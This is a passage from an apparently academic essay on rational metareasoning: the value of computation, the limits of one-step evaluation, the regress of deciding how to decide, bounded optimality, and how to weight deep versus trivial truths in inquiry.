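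*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) gives the example of a chess player whose best move so far is with a pawn, and who is deciding whether to examine it further or look at a bishop move. Suppose she thinks she has a 60% chance of winning with the pawn move and a 55% chance with the bishop move. Ten minutes spent analyzing the bishop move will change her estimate for it to either 65% or 45%, with equal probability. If it rises to 65%, she will switch and gain five percentage points, so the analysis is worth 2.5 points on average, before subtracting the value of her time. If the analysis could only change the estimate to 58% or 52%, she would play the pawn move anyway, so by this calculation the analysis would be worth nothing.

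The subscript in VOC₁ means we assume the program will act immediately after this computation. Judging computations this way is called one-step evaluation. For the full value of computation, VOC, we assume the program will continue to reason in the best possible way after running c, and we subtract the expected cost of all the reasoning.

To define the full value precisely, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat reasoning as a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of repeated choice in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. In a metalevel decision process, the actions are computations:

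- A state is the list of results the reasoner has obtained so far.
- An action is either a further computation or the decision to stop.
- A computation adds one result to the list, with a probability that depends on the results already there.
- Each computation has a reward of −c, where c is its cost. Stopping has a reward equal to the expected utility of the act that then looks best, and it ends the process.

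Write V(s) for the most the reasoner can expect from state s, and U(s) for the reward for stopping there. If computation E would produce result e with probability P(e | s), then

V(s) = max{ U(s), max_E [ −c + Σₑ P(e | s) V(s, e) ] }.

The reasoner compares stopping now with running the best next computation, assuming she will also choose well after seeing its result. If she can run only a limited number of computations, she can find the best choice at each step by starting from the last possible choice and working backwards.

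In Jonas's truth table example, the states are the rows he has completed, and the actions are to fill in the next row or stop. Suppose each row again costs him 10p, which is 0.01 in units of inaccuracy, and that when he stops he loses an amount equal to his expected inaccuracy.

| True rows so far | Expected loss if he stops | Reduction from the next row alone | Expected loss, including cost, if he continues |
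|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.01000 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.01500 |
| 1 | 0.1094 | 0.0156 | 0.01750 |
| 0 | 0.0586 | 0.0039 | 0.01875 |

After three true rows, he can settle the question for 0.01. After two, he pays 0.01 for the next row and has a 1/2 chance of needing the last one as well, so his expected cost is 0.015. Working back to the start in the same way gives 0.01875, the 19p he expected to spend. He would lose more than that, 0.0586, by stopping at once, so he should draw up the table.

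The equation also implies that a reasoner following the best policy can lose more by deliberating than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. The reasoner can simulate the uncertain option, and each simulation is a success or a failure. If each simulation lowers her final payoff by a small enough amount, the best policy is to continue as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. She will almost certainly stop eventually, but the two numbers can stay close for any length of time. Each simulation is worth running when she runs it, but together the simulations can lower her payoff by more than she could have gained.

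### Why one-step evaluation stops too early

If Jonas looks only one step ahead, he never starts, because the first row is worth 0.0039 and costs 0.01. But if someone filled in that row for him and it came out true, he would continue to the end, because each later row is worth more than 0.01 on its own. With this table, one-step evaluation gives the wrong answer whenever a row costs between about 0.004 and 0.031.

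Hay and colleagues prove that one-step evaluation never makes a reasoner continue when she ought to stop. If one more computation followed by acting is better than acting now, then the best plan can't be to act now. But one-step evaluation often makes her stop when she ought to continue, since changing her mind may take several computations. They also prove that she should stop if one-step evaluation recommends stopping in her present state and in every state she could reach from it. Jonas doesn't meet this condition at the start, because after one true row, one-step evaluation would recommend continuing.

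Callaway, Gul and colleagues note in *Learning to select computations* (2017) that one-step evaluation is optimal when each computation brings a smaller improvement than the one before. Logical questions often have the opposite pattern, as Jonas's table does. For example, a mathematician may get no use out of a proof until she completes its last line.

Delayed benefits can cause problems even when each computation takes very little effort. Suppose a reasoner has 25 options and knows nothing about their success rates, so she considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes in n simulations of an option, she should expect it to succeed with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/2 for an option she hasn't simulated and 2/3 for one she has simulated once, successfully.

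Once any option has succeeded in its first simulation, no further simulation has a positive one-step value. An untried option could at best match the leading option's expected success rate of 2/3, and a failure would lower the leading option's rate to 1/2, which is still no worse than that of the untried options. So a reasoner who looks one step ahead will stop and choose an option she expects to succeed two thirds of the time, although the best of the 25 probably has a success rate above 90%.

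Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), called the one-step assumption untenable in general but still used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Solving the whole metalevel decision process would fix this problem, but it is usually too much work. Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise, the blinkered policy, under which a reasoner considers any number of further computations, provided that they all concern the same option. In the example with 25 options, she can consider what several simulations of an untried option might show, so she no longer has to stop because one is not enough.

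They ran 1,000 trials of the policy on a problem like this with 25 options and a wide range of penalties for computation. It did significantly better than every policy they compared it with. One-step evaluation stopped improving as the penalty fell, because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change the choice.

One of the other policies was UCB1, which comes from the theory of bandit problems. These problems involve choosing repeatedly among gambles, such as slot machines, where every play wins or loses real money, so it makes sense to avoid a machine that seems bad. But a simulated loss is no worse for a reasoner than a simulated win, so the reasoner may do well to examine an option that looks poor but could be the best. Bandit policies also don't specify when to stop.

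The same issue arises in Go programs that choose moves by simulating games. Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a leading program at the time, to choose which first move to simulate by estimating the value of information instead of using a bandit rule. They also let it stop early and save unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the version with the bandit rule. This is good evidence that the value of a computation is a better guide than the reward in a simulation. It doesn't show that the program chose its computations optimally, because the program still used the bandit rule for every move after the first in a simulation.

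The blinkered policy assumes that each computation bears on only one option. This assumption often fails in logic, because one lemma may help to prove several theorems. Callaway and colleagues took an approach that doesn't need it. They started from two bounds on the benefit of a computation, ignoring the time and other resources it uses. The benefit is at least that of running the computation and then acting, and at most that of learning everything relevant to the decision. For Jonas's first row, these bounds are 0.0039 and 0.0586.

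Their method estimates the benefit as a weighted average of the two amounts and a third, the benefit of learning everything relevant to that computation. It subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost. The program finds the best weights by trying different ones on many practice problems, so it doesn't have to solve each decision process, but it needs the practice problems to be similar.

They first tested the learned policy on a yes-or-no prediction, for which the program could gather evidence up to 29 times. It was at most about 5% worse than the optimal policy. When the optimal policy used more than one piece of evidence, the learned policy was on average 20% better than one-step evaluation. They then tested it on a choice among two to five options, and on plans in which each step affects which rewards are available later. The table gives the average reward after subtracting a penalty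 for computation, with the planning results divided by the number of steps.

| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| One-step evaluation | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Blinkered (extended for planning) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Always computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |
| Optimal | 0.660 | too slow to compute for larger plans |

Always computing as much as possible was far worse than stopping too early. The blinkered policy, which assumes that each computation bears on only one option, was very close to optimal for choosing an option, where that assumption holds. The learned policy was better at planning, where one computation can bear on many plans.

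Callaway and colleagues also imagined an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1 unit, and failing to evacuate a city that suffers major damage costs 20. The manager starts with a credence of 10% that each city will need evacuating, so without further information she would evacuate them all. One reassuring simulation would reduce her credence for a city to 5%, where evacuating and not evacuating have the same expected cost. So a single simulation can't save her anything, but two reassuring ones would reduce her credence to 3.3% and save a third of a unit.

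The learned policy led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities, and the benefit was greater with 30 cities than with 10. The policy took a few milliseconds to choose each simulation, while the simulations took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, so the time spent choosing hardly mattered.

These tests are easier than most logical questions in that the program starts with an exact model of what each computation might show and how likely each result is. Callaway and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. A mathematician choosing between two possible proofs has no such model, and a badly wrong model could lead her to choose the less promising proof.

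### What has followed

Later researchers have paid more attention to how much reasoning can follow a computation. In Sezener's example, a chess player who is running out of time may sensibly ignore a complicated move because she can't work through the complications, though the same move could be worth examining if she had an hour left. So Sezener defined two values for a computation, one for a reasoner who will do no more computing and another for one who can do an unlimited amount. In tests on artificial decision trees and the puzzle peg solitaire, programs using these values performed about as well as the best alternatives, or better.

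*Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies had used approximations or solved only very small problems, and it offers methods for substantially larger ones. Another difficulty is that a reasoner may not know how far she has progressed. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which reviews this research, distinguishes planning, where the planner knows which possibilities it has examined, from the control of attention and memory, where the controller has to infer the state of its own processes from limited signals. A mathematician halfway through a proof is often in the second position, because she may not know how close she is to finishing.

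Researchers now often train systems to decide when to compute. *When to Plan* (2026) trains agents to choose between reacting quickly and planning, and treats the use of computation as a series of choices over a whole task. *DeepJEPA* (2026) still uses a one-step rule. Its system predicts the results of possible actions and refines each prediction up to four times, as long as it expects the next refinement to reduce the error by more than a set amount. This rule is reasonable if the early refinements help most, but it could stop too soon if an improvement required two refinements together. Language models face similar choices when they divide a fixed amount of reasoning among several problems, and they respond only weakly to the points at stake, according to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026).

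Tuisov gives a general theory for cases where computations matter only through the resources they use and the final decision. It covers reasoners with a fixed limit on computation, reasoners who must weigh each computation's benefit against the resources it uses, and reasoners who must continue until they can prove that their answer is the best. A mathematician who insists on a proof is in the last group. She should choose steps that minimise the expected work remaining, and a step can be a good choice even if it leaves her no more confident of the theorem. But the theory requires a probability for each possible result of a computation before she runs it, and Tuisov leaves open how to estimate these probabilities in practice.

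## Must one also decide how to decide what to think about?

Estimating the probabilities that Tuisov's theory requires also takes time. Sezener's chess player, for example, can work out the value of analysing the bishop move only if she has some idea of how much the analysis might change her mind. Her clock keeps running while she thinks about that, and she may wonder whether this extra thinking is worth the time. Answering that question would take even more time.

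### The regress

The problem can be put as an argument:

1. A reasoner ought not to run a computation until she has worked out that it is worth its cost.
2. Working this out is itself a computation with a cost.
3. So before she runs any computation, she ought to have run another one.

So she can never begin, and thinking faster wouldn't help. Suppose assessing a computation always takes half as long as running it. Assessing a one-hour proof attempt takes thirty minutes, assessing that assessment takes fifteen, and so on. The assessments add up to only an hour, but there is still no first step, because each assessment has to wait for another.

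The simplest reply is to reject step 1. Russell and Wefald's rule is to run the computation with the highest value, and a person can do that without having calculated the value. A milder problem remains if the chess player does spend five minutes assessing the bishop analysis, because the formula for the value of the analysis leaves out those minutes. The economist Lipman (1991) asks in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* why people who choose actions imperfectly, because choosing better takes effort, wouldn't also choose their methods of deciding imperfectly.

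The omission is sometimes harmless, as in the tornado example, where choosing a simulation took almost no time compared with running it. It matters more when choosing a line of thought takes about as long as following it.

### Lipman's construction

Lipman imagines someone choosing between $100 and a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number, so logic determines which option is better, but she doesn't know which one that is.

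Like Hacking, Lipman represents the reasoner's ignorance with a set of states she considers possible, some of which logic rules out. Her initial set of options, D₀, consists of the two prizes, and the set S₀ consists of the states that describe her uncertainty about them.

She can also try to reduce that uncertainty, for example by testing the number on a calculator. So the next set, D₁, contains every procedure she could use to choose a prize. A procedure specifies what she will do first and how she will respond to each possible result. But she may not know how long the test takes, or whether her calculator can handle the number. This uncertainty, S₁, gives her more options, such as buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language. Adding these options to D₁ produces D₂, and so on.

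Lipman asks whether this expansion ever stops. It would stop at a fixed point, which is a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the reasoner's uncertainty about those options.

The expansion may not stop at any of the sets D₀, D₁, D₂, …, even though there are infinitely many of them. Consider a procedure that runs a computation about S₀, then one about S₁, then one about S₂, and so on without end. It uses every level, so it belongs to none of the numbered sets. We can add a new set after all the numbered ones to include it, but that set may bring new uncertainty, in which case the expansion continues.

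Lipman proves that the expansion reaches a fixed point if it continues far enough past the finite levels. Each procedure can draw on only a limited number of levels, although the limit may be infinite. At some later level, every collection of earlier levels within that limit stops short of it. Every procedure available at that level must therefore have appeared earlier, so there is nothing left to add. The finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and a finite limit on how many levels it can draw on, and if there is a maximum number of steps, which are conditions that a reasoner with a deadline probably meets.

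The proof makes two main assumptions. First, there is a limit to how many aspects of the person's uncertainty a single computation can draw on. Without some such restriction, there would be too many computations for any set of states to describe her uncertainty about them, and no fixed point would exist. Second, adding options doesn't change how good the earlier ones seem to her. This is reasonable because the economist adds the options when building the model, and the person never works through the levels herself.

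Lipman assumes that, at the fixed point, she chooses whatever seems best to her. The list includes every way of thinking further about the choice, so there is no higher level at which she might choose badly. Savage had asked whether allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox. Lipman quotes this question at the start of his paper and shows that it need not.

However, the result gives her very little guidance. Lipman proves that a suitable set of options exists without showing how to construct it, and he takes her view of those options as given. That view may be badly mistaken, and it may depend on how the problem is presented. In his example, a player with 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second strategy on the list is always better than the first, but may well miss the better strategy if it is in row 20,000.

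In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) later showed how to derive the states a person considers possible from her preferences. This could help an economist predict her choices, but it can't help her form those preferences. The theory requires only that she do what looks best now, counting further thought as one of her options, so a student who spends an hour on a one-mark formula meets its standard if that seemed the best thing to do. Even at the fixed point, no procedure can remove all her uncertainty about that procedure.

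In *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, Igor Douven (2002) surveys earlier discussions of the regress. He calls it a fiction that a person is simply given the options she chooses among, and argues that a recognisably Bayesian theory can do without that fiction. This matters for logical questions because a mathematician has to think of a proof strategy before she can assess it. She could also spend her time looking for more strategies, but she can't assess that search by listing what she will find.

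### How hard is the choice of a computation?

Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that even simple versions of choosing the best computation can be very hard. A reasoner therefore may not be able to ignore the higher levels of the regress, as it could if the choice were always quick.

Their results use standard classes from computer science. A problem is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and an NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. Nobody knows a quick method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer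 can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE-hard problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

| Task | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing time among problems | Given how good each answer will be after any amount of work, is there a way to divide N steps that achieves a total quality of K? | NP-complete |
| Choosing which option to evaluate | Given the cost and possible results of evaluating each option, is it best to begin with option 1 if there are N units of effort to spend? | NP-hard |
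| Choosing which queries to make | Given some possible states of the world and the answers that fit each one, is there a plan of at most N queries with an expected utility of G? | PSPACE-hard, and still NP-hard if each state allows only one answer to each query |

For the first task, Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that can improve the routes of its delivery lorries in three cities before morning. With five hours of computing time, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, for a saving of 2.5. With one more hour, it should instead spend all six on the third city, for a saving of 4.

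Dividing time among problems can be hard because work on a problem may achieve nothing until it passes some threshold. If each additional hour were worth no more than the one before, there would be a quick method for dividing the time. Proofs often have such thresholds, so logical questions tend to be among the hard cases.

But the first result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the difficulty may appear only when the numbers are very large. A program can divide sixty minutes among ten exam questions, in one-minute units, by building a table of the highest total mark for each number of questions and minutes, which takes only about 17,000 additions. A student's main difficulty is that she doesn't know in advance how many marks each minute will earn.

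The task about queries allows for this kind of uncertainty. In another example, a robot reaches a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. The wrong move destroys the robot, so it must be sure before it acts. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because a "yes" would prove that the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land, even though this test could never settle the question alone. The expected utility of starting with this test is 5/12, compared with 1/3 for starting with either of the others.

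Conitzer and Sandholm don't regard their results as an argument against reasoning about reasoning. The results concern methods that find the best choice in every case, so they don't rule out methods that are usually fast or that find a nearly optimal choice. But the results do show that a reasoner can't assume that choosing well takes negligible computation.

Stuart Russell, who had developed the value of computation with Wefald, came to a similar view. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, he and Subramanian write that choosing the best computations is often harder than the problem they are supposed to solve. So a reasoner who can't solve a problem perfectly gains nothing by trying to find the perfect way to think about it. This objection is convincing against optimal metareasoning, but it doesn't apply to approximations that take little computation, which Russell and Subramanian accept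 have proved useful. Russell and Wefald's Othello program used one.

### A standard applied from outside

Elga and Rayo avoid the regress by treating expected utility as a standard for judging Watson's choice. Watson doesn't have to calculate it himself. A theorist describes his state of mind and asks whether the thought he turned to had the highest expected utility, given his credences at the time.

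Their model needs this interpretation. Suppose Watson isn't attending to "S & ¬W" but could. If he had to calculate the value of attending to it himself, he would have to think about it first, so there would be nothing left to decide. The theorist can do the calculation without changing what Watson has in mind.

Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this doesn't tell Watson how to choose. At some point, they say, a person must pick an option without assessing how she chose it. Her choice can still be the right one, just as a chess player can make the best move without being able to explain it. Their view therefore still distinguishes good from bad choices of what to think about, and someone can use it afterwards to see where she went wrong, but it doesn't help her while she is choosing.

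It may also require too much of her. The best next thought by her own credences might be one that no person could reliably find, for the reasons Conitzer and Sandholm give. Elga and Rayo could rightly reply that a standard can be correct even if nobody always meets it. But they offered their theory as an alternative to one that required more of Watson than he could do, so this reply is harder for them to make than for a defender of omniscience.

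### Choosing a whole program

Russell and Subramanian want a standard that a real reasoner can meet, so they evaluate programs instead of individual thoughts. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, write this as

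P_opt = argmax V(f(P, M), E, U), over all programs P that can run on M.

Here M is the machine and f(P, M) is the behaviour that program P produces on it. V is the expected value of that behaviour in environment E, as measured by U.

Suppose a student sits many one-hour exams. If she spends the first fifteen minutes working out which questions to attempt, she chooses perfectly and averages 60 marks. If she starts with the questions that carry the most marks and abandons any that takes longer than eight minutes, she averages 65. The second method is better, even though it sometimes makes her give up a minute before she would have found the answer. Her score already reflects the time she spends choosing questions, deciding how to choose them, and so on, so that time doesn't need to be counted separately and there is no infinite regress.

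For a single logical question, however, this standard brings back logical omniscience. If Watson's environment contains only Moriarty's problem, the best program for him is one that states the right answer immediately, whether or not he has any reason to believe it. To avoid this, we have to judge programs on a range of problems too wide for any of them to store all the answers, and which program counts as best then depends on the range we choose.

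It can also be very hard to find the best program, so Russell and Subramanian define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor, such as 4, would make it do at least as well as any other program on the original machine. The same factor has to work for all problems above some level of complexity. Under this standard, a reasoner can spend half her time deciding what to think about, because a machine twice as fast would make up for it.

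Russell and Subramanian also construct programs that have the property whatever the time pressure. One way to cope with an unknown deadline is to make a series of attempts lasting one minute, two minutes, four minutes and so on. If the deadline arrives at any point after the first minute, the longest completed attempt will have taken more than a quarter of the time so far. On a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as a single attempt planned for the actual deadline, provided that longer attempts give better answers. Without the faster machine, however, no attempt will be long enough for a problem that needs all the available time.

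The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass also treat programs as the things a person chooses, but they subtract the cost of running the program from her payoff. In the example of the two prizes, a program that takes the $100 without testing the number is worth $100. If her credence that the number is prime is 1/2, a program that tests the number first is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $200 = $150, minus the cost of the test, so she should choose it if the test costs less than $50. Halpern and Pass also let her be unsure how long a program will take and what it will return, so she need not be logically omniscient about programs.

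But their framework leaves out the effort of choosing the program. That assumption is reasonable for an engineer who picks a program once, at leisure, and runs it a million times, but much less so for a student who has to pick her method during the exam. Lipman's question about imperfect methods of deciding applies here too. She can learn from either approach to settle on a method beforehand and not reconsider it at every step.

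### Rules of thumb

Most people learn their methods from teachers or by trial and error rather than designing them. A mathematician may habitually look for a counterexample before she attempts a proof, or drop a lemma after a week without progress. In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad defends a consequentialist account of inquiry, which judges ways of inquiring by their results. On an account like this, the mathematician can be rational to follow her habit without calculating its value each time, as long as it tends to work well for someone with her abilities and problems.

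Software that chooses other software relies on similar rules of thumb. An automated machine-learning tool must pick a learning method for a dataset, and it can usually evaluate a method only by training a model with it. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe one tool that starts with the methods that did well on earlier datasets, and another that calculates when to stop looking for new methods and re-examine the best ones so far. In 2021, they had the impression that such tools did not choose optimally.

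A reasoner can also accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a program that draws options at random, favouring those it already has reason to think good, and is more likely to accept better ones. In a simulation with a million options, stricter acceptance produced better choices, but each improvement took more searching than the last. The amount of searching doesn't depend on how many options there are, as long as the proportion of good ones stays the same. Someone still has to decide how strict the program should be, and therefore how long it should think.

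Rules of thumb don't remove that decision, but they make it rarer. The mathematician could spend a day each year checking how many of the lemmas she dropped someone later proved. If most of them needed only another week's work, she should work longer on each lemma before dropping it. The review takes one day, however many times she has used her rule for dropping lemmas. She can adopt an annual review because it seems better than never checking, without showing that it is ideal.

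Her record is a good guide only if her next problem resembles the old ones. Frege could not have learned from experience how often a system like his contained a contradiction, because he had just invented it. A habit of testing new axioms on strange cases might have led him to the instance Russell singled out, but he would still have had to guess how long to keep looking.

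## Which logical questions matter when no decision depends on them?

A student in an exam can rank questions by their marks, and Jane can rank hers by what the contract is worth. A mathematician who studies prime numbers for their own sake usually has no such measure. If she only wants accurate credences, the theory so far implies that she should do whatever work will reduce her inaccuracy most for the time it takes. This is bad advice because there are so many easy truths.

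### The problem of trivial truths

Suppose the mathematician could settle a lemma about primes in a forty-hour week. Her credence in it is 0.5, so she expects to reduce her inaccuracy by 0.25. She could instead spend the week testing random six-digit numbers for divisibility by 7. Before each test, her credence that the number is divisible is 1/7, so her expected inaccuracy is 1/7 × 6/7 ≈ 0.122. Each test takes her twenty seconds and reduces it to zero.

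| Work | Questions settled in 40 hours | Expected gain from each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lemma | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tests for divisibility | 7,200 | 0.122 | 882 |

Three tests take a minute and are worth more than the lemma, so if every sentence counts equally, she should never attempt the lemma. Using her average inaccuracy instead of the total doesn't change this, because it divides both gains by the same number of sentences.

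She might reply that the lemma's consequences count too, but if the tests' consequences also count, both kinds of work settle infinitely many questions and counting no longer favours either. A general result about primes would settle many particular cases. Likewise, if 7 divides 100,002, it also divides 200,004, 300,006 and every other multiple of 100,002.

Carr's *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* discusses the same difficulty for scientific questions. Philosophers usually avoid it by measuring accuracy over a finite agenda of propositions. But Carr points out that the propositions left off the agenda are also true or false, so a concern for accuracy alone can't justify ignoring them.

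Carr also argues that inquiry does not aim at accuracy. A biologist finds an isolated ecosystem that will develop in unpredictable ways. She can observe it, or she can burn it to ash and then predict its future almost perfectly. Burning it would make her beliefs about it more accurate, but the norms of inquiry surely don't require this. Carr concludes that inquirers should discover truths, and that creating truths that are easy to know doesn't count as success.

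One could object that observing the ecosystem might reveal general laws of biology, which matter more than local facts about ash. Carr replies by adding many similar ecosystems to the example. Those would probably reveal any such laws anyway.

Nobody can alter a theorem to make it more predictable. The closest equivalent is perhaps inventing definitions. A mathematician could call a number "grue-seven" if it is 3, 8 or 41, and would immediately know many truths about grue-seven numbers. Carr's distinction explains why this is not an achievement. But it doesn't help with the tests for divisibility, because the mathematician discovers those answers, which were already true.

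### Giving some truths more weight

An obvious remedy is to count some propositions more than others. Write c(p) for a person's credence in proposition p, and v(p) for its truth value, which is 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false. If λ(p) is the weight of p, her weighted inaccuracy is

Σₚ λ(p) (c(p) − v(p))².

Pérez Carballo (2018) proves in *Good Questions* that if the weights are fixed and positive, a person still expects her own credences to be less inaccurate than any others. This holds because each term of the sum has its lowest expected value at her own credence, and multiplying the term by a positive number doesn't change where that minimum is.

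The theorems about expected accuracy still apply, but they place no limits on the weights. The mathematician should work on the lemma if its weight is more than about 3,530 times that of each test, and otherwise should do the tests. We therefore need some reason to choose one ratio of weights over another.

Pérez Carballo looks for a non-practical reason to prefer some questions to others. He starts from the idea that a true botanical theory is worth more than true beliefs about the number of plants in North Dakota, even to someone who will never grow anything. He first considers how far we can rank questions by the gain in accuracy we expect from answering them.

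Even when no decision depends on the answers, one question can sometimes be more worth investigating than another because its answer is expected to make your credences more accurate. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an 80% chance of landing tails, and someone will toss it three times. You can learn either whether the coin is biased or how the first toss will land, and each answer tells you something about the other question. If your credence that the coin is biased is 0.5, learning whether it is biased reduces your expected inaccuracy over all the possible outcomes by 0.11, while learning the result of the first toss reduces it by 0.086. Learning about the bias is better if your credence is between 0.3 and 0.6, but learning the toss is better at 0.2 or 0.7.

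The ranking also depends on how we measure inaccuracy. Under a logarithmic measure, the toss is the better question at a credence of 0.3, and the bias is better at 0.7. Neither measure captures much of what makes the bias seem the deeper question.

His next case separates depth from accuracy. Suppose you have seen four heads in five tosses, which has raised your credence that the coin is biased towards heads from 0.5 to about 0.72. You also have a credence of 0.72 that somebody minted the coin five days ago, and you think the two claims are independent. You are certain of everything else in the example, so learning the bias can't help you predict later tosses. Settling either question would improve your accuracy by the same amount. Even so, Pérez Carballo thinks it is better to learn about the bias, because the bias may explain why you saw four heads.

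A mathematician can be in the same position. Suppose she has proved that a pattern holds and considers two unproved lemmas equally likely to be true. The first would show why the pattern holds, while the second is an isolated claim about an unrelated equation. Most mathematicians would rather settle the first.

### Measuring explanation

To turn this preference into weights, Pérez Carballo needs a measure of how well one claim explains another. He uses stability. On this measure, a good explanation of a fact shows that the fact could not easily have been otherwise.

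In his example, you return to your office and find that the papers in your pile of student essays are all copies of a colleague's article. One explanation is that several people happened to print the article just before you collected your printing. Another is that your colleague got into your office and replaced the pile. Even if you think both explanations are equally likely, the second makes the result much more stable, because under the first, a few seconds' difference at the printer would have changed it.

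For a fact e and a possible explanation p, he lists background conditions and asks, for each one, whether p guarantees that e would still have held without it. The stability s(e, p) is the proportion of conditions for which the answer is yes. He sets the weight of p at 1/(1 + s). This is a slip, because the weight multiplies the penalty for error, so a smaller weight makes mistakes about explanatory claims matter less, which is the opposite of what he wants. Multiplying by 1 + s instead would have the effect he describes.

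Even with that correction, the weights run only from 1 to 2. If the lemma has the maximum weight and each divisibility test has the minimum, the lemma is worth 0.5, and five tests together are worth 0.61. Pérez Carballo offers his measure only as a proof of concept, so he could choose a formula with a wider range, but he would then have to justify that range.

Stability also seems unsuitable for mathematics. A theorem would have been true whatever the background conditions were, so it is perfectly stable under every proposition, and every possible explanation of it gets the same weight. Pérez Carballo gives a second version that uses a person's own credences about what would still have held, but someone certain that e is a theorem will give the same answer under every p. A mathematical version would need a different measure, such as how many of a theorem's assumptions one could drop without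 invalidating the proof.

He also acknowledges that weights like these can look ad hoc. The date of minting explains nothing in his example, but it would explain why the coin was shiny if that were one of the facts under discussion. He doubts that counting the facts each claim explains would solve this, because some explanations are better than others. He therefore makes the weights relative to a particular fact that someone wants to explain. Once she has chosen that fact, it is not up to her which claims explain it, but his account doesn't tell her how to choose it.

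### Trivialities and interests

In another approach, which truths matter depends on people's interests. The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed in 1986 that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". He used this rule to argue that people are not obliged to believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

Friedman makes the rule more precise in *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* (2017). A question is junk for a person at a given time if having beliefs about it would serve none of her interests. Under the rule, she must not believe an answer to a junk question. Junk need not be obvious or easy. For example, a theorem with a hundred-page proof is junk for almost everyone.

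Friedman argues that this rule, like the window case, counts against the evidential norms, because under it, whether a belief is permissible depends on the believer's interests. Anyone who keeps purely evidential norms must accept that their interests will often override those norms.

Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota reject Friedman's rule (*In Defense of Clutter*, 2022). Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain, and that your neighbour will take an umbrella if it does. You don't care whether he takes one, but the question crosses your mind as you walk the dog, and you see the answer at once. They think you may obviously accept that answer, although Friedman's rule forbids it.

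Someone could defend the rule by saying that you became interested in the umbrella when you asked yourself about it. Balcerak Jackson and his co-authors reply that the rule would then forbid almost nothing, because people could escape it by asking the question. It would also no longer make belief depend on practical interests in any serious sense. Reading the rule as requiring you either to withhold the belief or to change your interests doesn't help either, since it would be strange to start caring about umbrellas so that you could believe what your evidence supports.

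They suggest that people ought not to ask or consider junk questions, but that if you do ask one, you may answer it as the evidence supports. They mean "ought" in a sense weaker than "must". If inquiring were your job, asking junk questions would earn you a bad review, but perhaps not get you fired. They apply the same norm to logic. You ought not to go through all the consequences of your beliefs asking whether each is true, but if you do ask about one, you should answer it correctly.

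This seems a better rule for a limited reasoner, because most of the effort comes before the belief. The mathematician spends twenty seconds on each division, and accepting the result takes no noticeable time. The rule also allows her to pick up useless facts on the way to useful ones. If she reads a long proof to learn one technique, for example, she will come to believe many lemmas she doesn't care about.

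But the rule only excludes questions, so it doesn't help her choose between two that both serve her interests. It also doesn't exclude the tests for divisibility if she enjoys them. And if junk means whatever will in fact serve no interest, she often can't identify it. The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that his work had no practical use, but cryptographers have relied on number theory since the 1970s. She could instead count as junk whatever she expects to serve no interest, but then she has to estimate the value of questions again.

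### Are the weights just a matter of taste?

*Perspectives, Questions, and Epistemic Value* (2020) argues that only true answers to relevant questions have fundamental epistemic value. Relevance depends on the inquirer's interests, social role and background assumptions. On this view, the results of the tests for divisibility have no such value unless someone has a reason to care about them, but the view also explicitly makes the value of an answer depend on who is asking.

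That dependence is less of a problem because many weights follow from others. Suppose the mathematician values settling a famous conjecture at 1,000. If she estimates that proving the lemma would raise her chance of settling it from 5% to 25%, the lemma is worth 200 to her, even if she has no interest in it for its own sake. Her estimate could be wrong, since the lemma might not help. But because she can derive weights this way, she needs to choose basic weights only for the few questions whose answers she wants for their own sake.

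Those basic weights are harder to defend. If one mathematician cares more about knots and another cares more about primes, it is hard to see what would show that either is mistaken. Both would probably prefer a lemma that explains many of their results to one that explains none, so explanation gives them some common ground. But someone who gave every six-digit number the same weight as the conjecture would break no rule of probability, and we could criticise her only by appealing to explanation or to what people care about.

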